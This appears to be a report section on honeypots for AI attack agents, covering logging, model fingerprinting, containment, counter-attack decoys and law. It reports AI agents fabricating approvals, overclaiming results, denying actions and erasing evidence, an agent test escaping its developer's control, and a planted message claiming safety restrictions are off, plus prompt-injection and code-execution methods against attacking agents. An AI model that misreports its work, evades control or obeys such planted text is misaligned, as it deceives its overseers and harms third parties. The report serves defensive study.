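The first rule is to record at several layers. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy*, last revised in 2005, advises operators to log both on the network and on the decoy itself, so that one layer can fill the gaps in another. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center found a typical gap in a web honeypot's log, which left out the content of POST requests, such as the text a visitor submits in a form. A recording of the network packets contained it. Losing that text matters little if the visitor is a password-guessing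 script, but if it is an agent, the text may be the best evidence of which model is attacking. When traffic is encrypted, its content is unreadable in a packet recording, so the service also has to log each request after decrypting it.

The second rule is to store the records somewhere other than the decoy, because an intruder there could change or delete them, as many of Vetterl's intruders tried to do. A fast attacker leaves less time to copy the records. The suspected agent on AWS's decoy finished in 12.7 minutes, so a honeypot that copied its log elsewhere once an hour could have lost the record of the whole visit.

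The third rule is to make tampering evident. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to protect entries that a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. The core of the method is roughly this:

1. The machine and a separate trusted computer start with the same secret key.
2. For each new entry, the machine calculates a check value from the entry, the previous check value and the current key.
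3. It derives the next key from the current one, using a calculation that nobody can run backwards, and erases the current one.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. The intruder can write false entries from then on, but can't recalculate the earlier check values, so the trusted computer will detect if any of the first 500 entries has changed or disappeared. The check values can't restore a deleted entry, so the operator still needs a copy elsewhere. Ghifiardi's mock web service also chained its log entries with hashes.

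The fourth rule is to keep exact time. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, synchronises its honeypots' clocks over the network because each honeypot timestamps the packets it collects. Small clock errors didn't matter much when intruders typed their commands, but an agent can act fast enough for them to put events in the wrong order. If an agent reads a fake password on one decoy and uses it on another 348 milliseconds later, and the second decoy's clock is half a second slow, the combined log will show the agent using the password before reading it.

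An operator should also log the decoy's replies. Everything an agent learns about a honeypot comes from those replies, so its next step may make no sense without them. The operator can look up replies from a fixed script later, but a honeypot that uses a language model may answer the same command differently each time.

### Reading the log

*Know Your Enemy* also recommends that a trained professional watch the honeypot live whenever an intruder seems to have got in. That is much harder with an agent. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's timeline of the July intrusion, which covers about 17,600 actions in just under four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, day and night. The investigators reconstructed the actions from the agent's own logs, recovered from an outside computer it was using, and matched them with records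 from Hugging Face's systems. The reconstruction would have been far harder with only one set of records or with unreliable clocks.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse the log in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The company then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords in the log from reaching anyone else. Honeypot logs are full of the same kind of material, so operators would benefit from testing an analysis model before they need it.

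There were many records, and some were hard to interpret. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, reports in an article for the training organisation SANS that the records contained agent monologues and code from the test the agent was taking. The responders couldn't tell some of that code from real rootkits, which are tools for hiding in a system. They rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies.

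### Why an agent's own account is poor evidence

A log may contain an agent's description of its own work, either because the agent typed it into a form or because the attacker left reports exposed. In one laboratory run, the model Kimi-K3 told a decoy service that engineers had tested a substation's database connection under simulated load and checked that all the approvals were in place. It had made up both claims, and it sent them about nine seconds after its previous message.

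Agents also mislead their own operators, as ARTEX did when it reported planted secrets as genuine. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a real campaign in which Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) compared AI penetration-testing systems' claims with records of their actions and found that the claims could substantially overstate their success. Some systems treated unsupported observations as proof, and others guessed the answer or used the wrong test for success.

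It is harder to say how common this is. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, not of all sessions. Presumably few of the users were attacking anything.

Agents can also deny what they did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested what happens when a planted file can run in place of a software module an agent meant to use. The planted file ran in 62 trials. Agents showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of these, but mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports. In one trial, GLM-5.3 reported that the file had never run, but system records showed it had run 19 times.

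The state of the computer at the end of a trial was also misleading, because some agents deleted or overwrote the evidence that the file had run. A honeypot should therefore log every change to its files as it happens, instead of comparing the files before and after a visit. An industrial decoy should also record the simulated process separately. Zhou and colleagues did this in PLCBench and ignored the agents' own statements when scoring.

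An agent's report can look equally convincing to an operator whether or not the evidence supports it. *ATOBench* (2026) gave penetration-testing agents deceptive replies and found that they could write a plausible report after losing the evidence for it. But in one group of tests, the evidence supported the final report in 44 of the 45 runs in which the agent had the main evidence.

### Services that ask for something first

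Even an invented account may show which model wrote it. *Say Shibboleth*, published by Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues in November 2026, builds on this idea. Its title refers to a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of a word gave them away.

The team builds decoy services that hold something an attacker wants, and that release it only in return for informative input. The main example is an MCP server that appears to hold keys and passwords for several electrical substations:

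1. The agent opens a session. The service insists on the name of the model behind it, as if the protocol required this, and rejects obvious placeholders and the names of retired models.
2. The agent asks for one substation's keys.
3. The service first requires three pieces of writing, as a company with strict procedures might. They are an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
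4. The service hands over the keys once it has accepted the last text.
5. The defender later analyses the recorded names and texts to infer the model.

The first step produces declared evidence and the third produces behavioural evidence. Unlike Palisade's honeypot, neither requires the agent to follow an instruction hidden in the service's text. In the team's comparison, asking through the protocol revealed the agent's own model in 14 of 15 runs, while a well-known prompt injection revealed it in none of 30. Every agent that received the injection recognised it during the attack. This supports the concern that such text warns agents off, although the team tried only one published injection and didn't tune it.

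Declared names need interpretation because agents often try several. They gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. In one run, Grok-4.6 first gave the name of an old OpenAI model, gave its own name a few minutes later, and sent a total of 41 different names. The team therefore takes the first name that belongs to a language model and isn't on a list of common false answers. This rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name.

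The behavioural method compares writing style. A program counts the sequences of two to five characters in each text and gives more weight to the less common ones. It averages the results over the whole visit and picks the known model whose average is closest. Adding a new model requires only a few recorded attacks by that model, and no retraining.

### Measuring what a form field reveals

Some inputs reveal more than others. A request for a home page looks much the same whichever model sends it, while a paragraph about a maintenance window could differ a lot. *Say Shibboleth* defines the discriminative power of an input, written δ, as the average total variation distance between the inputs that two different attacker configurations would supply. A configuration is a particular model in a particular harness. Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are.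 For a field with a limited set of answers, it is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose a form has one field, "reason for change", and two models fill it in with these probabilities:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Key rotation | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Testing | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

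The differences add up to 100 points, and δ is half of that, or 0.5. It would be 0 if both models gave the same answers with the same probabilities, and 1 if they never gave the same answer, in which case a single visit would identify the model.

A defender who sees "maintenance" should guess model A, and otherwise model B. This guess is right 70% of the time for A and 80% of the time for B. If the two models are equally common, it is right 75% of the time overall, compared with 50% without the field.

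With more than two configurations, δ averages over all the pairs, so it can hide a pair that the field can't tell apart. Suppose a model C fills in the field exactly as A does. The three pairs then score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for an average of about 0.33, but no number of visits would separate A from C with this field.

Asking for more text helps only if the text contains something new. In one run, Kimi-K3 requested the keys to a second substation and resubmitted its earlier texts with the substation's name changed. These got past the service's ban on exact repeats but gave the defender almost no new information about the model.

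The team never calculated δ for the real services, because nobody knows every text a model might write. Instead, they ran simulated attacks on each draft and had another AI agent try to tell the attackers apart. So δ describes the designers' goal, but the accuracy figures are the evidence that the services work.

### How often it was right

The team tested 15 models in three popular general-purpose harnesses (Claude Opus 5 ran only in a fourth, Claude Code). Each agent received one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords or getting in unnoticed. The decoys included the MCP server and a change-approval desk, which both requested names and written text, and an SSH server, which requested only names.

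| Decoy service | Declared name alone | Behaviour alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| Change desk | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not tested | Not tested |

The ranges cover three kinds of test. In one, the program's training examples included attacks with the same models, tasks and harnesses. In the other two, the team left out either a task or a harness. The combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% across all three.

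Identifying the model from behaviour alone was much more accurate than guessing, which would be right 6.7% of the time with 15 models. On the MCP server, though, it was wrong more often than right. Accuracy also varied widely between models. Over all the services, it was 81% for runs with Grok-4.6 but only 21% for those with GLM-5.3.

The high combined figure therefore comes mostly from agents that gave their own names. The program uses the writing only when it has no valid name, and this added two or three percentage points. When the team told six models to hide their names, the accuracy of identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by behaviour alone still worked, falling only from 81% to 77%. (The 81% is higher than the figures in the table because it comes from a different test, with six attacking models and a single task.) The combined method also fell to 8%,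 because it accepts any valid name. The team later found that accepting only the names of models on file would have raised this to 79%.

### Identifying the harness

The harness leaves fewer traces in the writing, so the team built another decoy, a fake system for updating a fleet of computers, to identify the harness from how it handles tools. Ordinary work on this system reveals differences between harnesses. Some mask passwords before the model sees them, some stop a slow command earlier than others, and some run several tool calls at once rather than in turn.

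This decoy identified the harness in 92% of runs, which used Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode or Claude Code. The result is more convincing because the team wrote the rules in advance, partly from the harnesses' source code. In 44% of runs the evidence was decisive, and these answers were all correct. Another 47% were correct but relied on weaker signs that the model, rather than the harness, could have produced, for example by choosing to make one call at a time. Most of the failures were short visits that left little to analyse.

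The 92% figure for models is more impressive than the 92% for harnesses, because guessing would be right only one time in 15 for models but one time in four for harnesses. Claude Opus 5 was also the only model run in Claude Code, so the program could have recognized those runs by signs of the model rather than the harness. *Whose Agent Are You* (2026), which identifies web agents from their network and browser traces, partly avoids this problem by running three open-source agents on the same model. It can't do this for the commercial agents, which come with their own models.

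Knowing the harness would help people who build decoys, because in the Rouxii experiments the harness strongly affected how well the same model could tell decoys from real servers.

### Why Trace's 98% isn't comparable

Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) report a higher figure in *Trace*, which identifies the model behind an attack agent from the shell commands it runs on a honeypot. As *Say Shibboleth* describes the study, it named the right model family in 98% of sessions. It would be wrong to conclude that commands reveal more than prose does, because the two studies set very different tasks:

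| | *Trace* | *Say Shibboleth* |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 7 models, one from each family | 15 models, some closely related |
| What it identifies | Model family | Exact model, and separately the harness |
| Evidence | Shell commands | Declared names and written text |
| Situations | One scenario, with no variation in the task | Seven tasks, several harnesses and decoys |
| Accuracy | 98% | 90–92% combined, 36–54% from behaviour alone |

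Telling a DeepSeek model from a Qwen model is probably easier than telling two DeepSeek models apart. *Trace* had only one model from each family, while the 15 models in *Say Shibboleth* include two each from DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen. Using a single scenario also makes identification easier, since a program may learn how each model solves that particular puzzle and could then fail on a different one.

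The 98% should at least be compared with the figures for behaviour alone, because *Trace* doesn't use declared names. The closest comparison is the test with familiar tasks and harnesses, where behaviour alone scored 45% and 54%, but even this isn't fair, for the reasons above. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same sessions. That seems feasible because the SSH decoy in *Say Shibboleth* already records every command, though the team hasn't yet tried to infer the model from them.

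*AgentTrace* (2026) is unrelated to *Trace*, despite its name. It identifies models instructed to pose as GPT-4o, but in its setting the investigator can tell the agent what to do, which a honeypot operator can't.

### Models that nobody has on file

The accuracy figures for writing style all come from tests in which the right answer was one of the models the program was trained to recognize. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies browsing agents from their actions on a website, calls this the closed-set problem. In the more realistic open-set problem, some visitors run on models that the program wasn't trained to recognize, and it has to label them "unknown". The study tests this by leaving out one agent at a time.

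*Say Shibboleth* calls its method open-set because a defender can add a model without retraining the program. But the published rule always returns the closest known model, even when the attack came from a model that isn't on the list. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks come from unlisted models and the program correctly identifies 54% of the rest. It would name the right model for about 38 attacks (0.54 × 70) and the wrong one for about 62, including all 30 from unlisted models.

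A name declared by the agent can point to a model that the laboratory tests didn't cover. In a small trial on the internet, one of the services identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, though the tests had included neither. The name presumably came from the agent, because the style program had no sample of that model. The team reports no confirmation from the attacker's side and describes such findings as sparse.

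The episode also shows how quickly a reference collection goes out of date. The laboratory tests covered two versions of DeepSeek-V4, and its successor appeared in the trial before the paper was published. Developers release new models almost monthly. Each one needs new recordings, and the list of common false names needs updating as older models are retired. Harnesses change too, and an update that alters a time limit could make a rule wrong.

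Identifying models was also easier in the laboratory than it would be on the internet. The researchers pointed each agent at a decoy and ran most models in standard harnesses. They didn't test ARTEX, the harness that defenders most need to recognise in late 2026. ARTEX splits an attack among several agents, and if these ran on different models, a single visit could contain a mixture of styles. Most of the leading commercial models were also missing because they refused to carry out the attacks. The instructions an attacker uses to get around those refusals might also change how the model writes.

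### A model's name is not an operator's name

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that even a large log may contain little that distinguishes one model from another. In its first report, on July 16, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and could say that the harness looked like one for security research, but it didn't know which model was used. OpenAI (2026) identified the model five days later. Hugging Face wasn't running traps like those in *Say Shibboleth*, so the intrusion doesn't show that such traps would have failed.

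Two of OpenAI's models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No outside defender could have had samples of the prototype. A program that names only one model per attack would have missed at least one of the two.

Even correctly identifying the model would not have answered the most important question, which was who was behind the attack. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could have been responsible, and the model's name alone wouldn't have suggested that the attack was a test that had escaped its developer's control. Similarly, if 40 of 100 known criminal hacking groups used DeepSeek, identifying DeepSeek with certainty would still leave 40 suspects.

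A model's name is useful for grouping attacks and tracking which models attackers prefer over time. *Say Shibboleth* gives this as a goal for a larger network of honeypots. A defender can also use the name to work out which company to ask. A company that runs its own model may be able to find the attack in its records, as OpenAI did. But if the attacker runs a downloaded open model privately, the company that made it has no records to check.

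## How is a honeypot contained, and may it strike back?

Logs rarely show who is behind an attack, so some researchers have built honeypots that gain access to the attacker's computer. Most operators, though, worry that an attacker will use the honeypot to break into other people's computers.

### What containment costs

An intruder who takes over a decoy server may download a tool and start scanning other computers with it. If the decoy allows this, the defender learns what the tool does, but the intruder may break into someone else's computer from the defender's address. If the decoy blocks all outgoing traffic, the download fails, the log ends there, and the intruder may become suspicious.

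The Honeynet Project's rule was to put containment before recording. As a compromise, it usually placed a gateway between the decoys and the internet to limit the number of outgoing connections and, where possible, block or disarm recognisable attacks. In *The honeypot v2*, Bassill calls outbound filtering the single most valuable defence, but bases this on only six weeks of captures.

Operators usually also put decoys on a separate network with no route to real systems, fill them with invented records so that a thief gets nothing of value, and run them on disposable machines. Pironti and colleagues, for example, destroy and rebuild ICSLure after an infection.

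These measures don't stop every kind of harm. Intruders used Trend Micro's fake factory to turn stolen airline miles into gift cards, which took only a few ordinary web connections that a traffic limit would probably have let through. Someone still has to watch the decoy and decide when to end a visit.

An emulated decoy can still be used to attack others, even though it gives an intruder no real computer to take over. Cowrie, which only imitates a command line, had a flaw that let visitors make it send unlimited web requests to addresses they chose. Attackers could have used other people's honeypots to flood a third party's website while hiding their own addresses. Cowrie's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-34469, in version 2.9.0. Researchers have also disclosed weaknesses in other honeypot software.

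A traffic limit on a separate machine would have prevented most of the harm, because it would have worked even if Cowrie's code was faulty. Some vulnerable copies are presumably still running, since Vetterl and Clayton found many honeypots that were years out of date.

### Pumps and plant operators

Industrial decoys can also cause physical harm, since an intruder who controls a real pump or motor could break it and injure someone nearby. The equipment needs safety limits that no one can change over the network, such as a hard-wired cut-off switch. Limits in the PLC's program aren't enough, because an intruder may rewrite that program. Simulating the physical process avoids the danger because the intruder then controls only a computer model.

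The plant's own staff may also mistake the decoy for real equipment. Suppose a waterworks installs a decoy pump controller whose alarms appear on the same screen as the real ones. An operator might start a pump in response to a false low-water alarm. Or operators might get used to dismissing false alarms and then ignore a real one. An engineer could load a safety update onto the decoy instead of the real controller.

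It is therefore safer to send the decoy's alarms only to the security team and to tell the plant's staff which devices are fake, though an intruder who reads the staff's email or documents may find out too.

### What agents change

Limits on a honeypot's outbound traffic have to work automatically, because agents leave people less time to step in. ARTEX's burst of requests to a nonexistent page averaged at least 236 a second. If an agent sent traffic out of a honeypot at that rate, and the honeypot's operator took ten minutes to respond to an alert, about 142,000 requests would leave first.

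Limits on outgoing connections also have to cover all visitors combined. If a honeypot allows each visitor 20 outgoing connections an hour, one intruder can't do much damage, but 700 agents, the number in the Hugging Face intrusion, could make 14,000.

If a decoy poses as a model server, attackers can also misuse its answers. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers hijack exposed AI services to run attack agents against third parties, without the owners' knowledge. If the decoy answers with a real language model, its replies may direct the next step of an attack on someone else. Blocking the decoy's outgoing connections doesn't prevent this, because the attacker still receives the replies. Fixed replies would avoid the problem, but the attacker will probably leave before revealing much.

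Agents and their operators also send text that the defender's AI tools may read. Bridges and colleagues describe a move towards AI agents that automatically analyse honeypot logs and act on the results. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that received 426,832 requests in four weeks. One message was disguised as an order from the system's operator, saying that all safety restrictions were off. It was presumably meant for the model on the decoy, but any model that later summarised the log would read it too.

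A model that treated such a message as true might leave an attack out of its summary. If it also controlled a firewall, it might block the wrong computer.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) addresses this risk by restricting what a defending model can do. Each agent sees limited monitoring data and must reply in a fixed format. An ordinary program then rejects any action that isn't on the agent's approved list. Of 18 trials against a simulated attack on a small company network, 13 produced a valid network block that contained the attack. The program rejected four replies for faulty formatting, and in the remaining trial the agent chose to do nothing.

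The approved list limits the damage a misled model can do. But if "block this address" is on the list, the model can still block the wrong address.

### Honeypots that strike back

Attack agents have the same weakness because they have to read what their targets send them. They also often download and run what they find. Three systems exploit these behaviors to disrupt the agent or run the defender's code on the attacker's side.

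Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) introduced the first, Mantis, in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. It waits until an agent breaks into a decoy, which is fairly good evidence of hostile intent, and then uses prompt injection. Its passive mode keeps the agent busy with pointless work and runs up the bill for the agent's model. Its active mode gets the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's machine.

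The researchers tested Mantis with three attack agents on three practice machines. Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of runs, and the agents broke into the real target in fewer than 3%. Without Mantis, they succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the agent, model and machine. The researchers chose machines that were all very easy to break into as the hardest case for the defence, because an agent can quickly find the real flaw and ignore the decoy. However, the agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models.

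Pasquini's next paper on the subject, *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026), concedes that such injections are now "mostly ineffective" because modern models recognise them. It describes a method in which the decoy makes running the defender's code look like a sensible step in the attack, without giving the agent any instructions.

The test used ten attack agents with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and three decoys. The agents ran the code in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, the model refused to start the attack.

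This result is striking, but the decoy was the only target, so the agents had nothing else to attack. The researchers also rebuilt the agents in a common framework and ran each combination only once. They used the method to build BlackSea, an open-source honeypot tool, but the 97.8% figure applies to the method, not to BlackSea itself.

NebuSec, a security company in San Francisco, built its honeypots specifically for ARTEX and released them on November 28, 2026. Its *ArtexPot* page advertises them as "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that NebuSec tested six decoys against an unmodified copy of ARTEX, running each three times with a DeepSeek model and three times with GPT-5.6. The decoys ran NebuSec's code in 33 of the 36 runs, in one case within 27 seconds. A seventh decoy, which NebuSec designed after seeing those results, worked in all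 eight of its runs.

NebuSec counted a run as a success only if the company could carry out four separate tasks on the attacker's side. Its code ran with full privileges in the container that held the operator's passwords and keys. But according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), NebuSec didn't show that it could get from there to the rest of the operator's computer.

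The Hacker News also points out that NebuSec chose the six scenarios itself and gave the two models different tasks. The 33 of 36 result therefore doesn't estimate how many real attackers a defender could catch. All eight of NebuSec's attempts at direct prompt injection failed, which fits what Pasquini found with newer models. The Danish security consultancy Baldur also got ARTEX to run its code, but documented only one run.

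Attackers can protect themselves fairly easily. Pasquini and colleagues advise developers of attack agents to assume that a target will take over the environment where the agent runs its commands. They recommend keeping passwords out of that environment, treating it as disposable and passing its outgoing traffic through a separate filter. Honeypot operators use much the same measures. The researchers could reach the operator's computer in 10 of the 12 attack systems they examined, so few developers had taken enough precautions by June 2026. But criminals who read this advice may soon follow it, and modified copies of ARTEX may already behave differently from the one NebuSec tested.

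### The case for striking back

Supporters see these tools as an inexpensive defense against attacks that cost little to launch. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, for example, include counter-attacks in what they call a "cost-effective defense framework". The spread of ARTEX makes this appealing, because people kept using it after its code was removed from GitHub. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed consoles, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal.

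A counter-attack could also reveal an attacker's objectives and results, which fingerprinting can't. Both were in the consoles that Check Point found open by accident. A defender who could read such a console might identify the operator and warn the other victims.

Some ways to interfere with an attack are milder than running code on the attacker's machine. *AgentTrap*'s decoy obtained attackers' API keys, the passwords for their AI services, in 18.8% of runs. A defender could report such a key to the company that issued it, which could shut down the agent. If the attacker had stolen the key, reporting it would probably also help its owner.

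Defenders can get much of the benefit without touching the attacker's systems, though. Canaries detected ARTEX in every run of Tracebit's test, and after such an alarm a defender can block the agent or move it to a shadow copy.

### Who might be hit

The main practical objection to striking back is that the defender often doesn't know whose computer the agent is using, and it may belong to another victim. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a counter-attack could have damaged the outside computer that held the agent's logs, and perhaps destroyed that evidence.

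Striking back could also hit authorised testers. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes how an agent authorised to test one company can stray onto another's systems, for example because an outdated address record points there. The second company would be right to treat the visit as unauthorised, but if it struck back, it could be attacking a security firm that made a mistake. Joensen, who carried out Baldur's demonstration, saw ARTEX quickly take an interest in companies that only resembled its target.

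Striking back could also harm the defender's own systems. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent took the bait, and any hostile code in it would have run on the defender's side. In a power station or waterworks, the machine contacting a decoy may well be a plant workstation that an attacker has taken over. Disabling it could interrupt the process the defender is trying to protect.

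Passive traps like the one in Mantis carry less risk, but they can still harm third parties. If the attacker is using a stolen API key or a hijacked model server, its owner pays for the agent's wasted work.

### Is it legal?

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing someone else's computer without authorisation. It is also a crime under the act to knowingly cause code to be transmitted and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. The act exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but not victims who strike back.

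The US Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) advises victims not to access or damage a system that seems to be involved in an attack. It warns that doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and that the system may belong to another victim. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given some victims a legal defence, but neither became law.

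A defender might argue that they didn't access the attacker's computer, because the attacker's own agent downloaded and ran the code. This argument is more plausible if the code only reveals that someone ran it. It is much weaker if the defender uses the code to look through the attacker's files, since breaking into a honeypot doesn't give the defender permission to search the attacker's computer.

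The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 seems to leave less room for this argument. Section 1 applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. A honeypot built to gain access to the attacker's machine appears to fit that description, even though the agent runs the code itself. The intent doesn't have to concern a particular computer, so not knowing whose machine will be affected is no defence. Section 3 also covers unauthorised acts, including reckless ones, that impair a computer. If the machine is in another country, that country's law may also apply.

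David reports that NebuSec, despite its slogan, offers ArtexPot only for research and demonstration and warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. The company designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and then disconnect. This limits the harm, but collecting even basic information from someone else's computer could still count as unauthorised access.

Recording a honeypot's visitors may fall under the US Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. § 2511), which generally forbids intercepting the contents of electronic communications but makes an exception for someone who is a party to them. A honeypot's operator can plausibly rely on this exception for commands sent to the honeypot. It fits less well if an intruder uses the honeypot to relay messages between other people, which is another reason to limit outgoing traffic. The act's exception for monitoring computer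 trespassers applies only to people acting on behalf of the government.

Consent is another exception, and some operators display a banner saying they monitor all use. Vetterl's experiment suggests that few visitors would be people who read it. An AI agent could read it, but it's unclear whether that would count as consent from the person who sent the agent.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to honeypot logs that contain personal data, which can include internet addresses. Recital 49 recognises processing data for network security as a legitimate interest, but only as far as it is strictly necessary and proportionate. Keeping an attacker's commands for analysis is fairly easy to justify on that basis, but keeping the files of an innocent person, such as the programmer whose coding agent connected to a fake model server, is harder.
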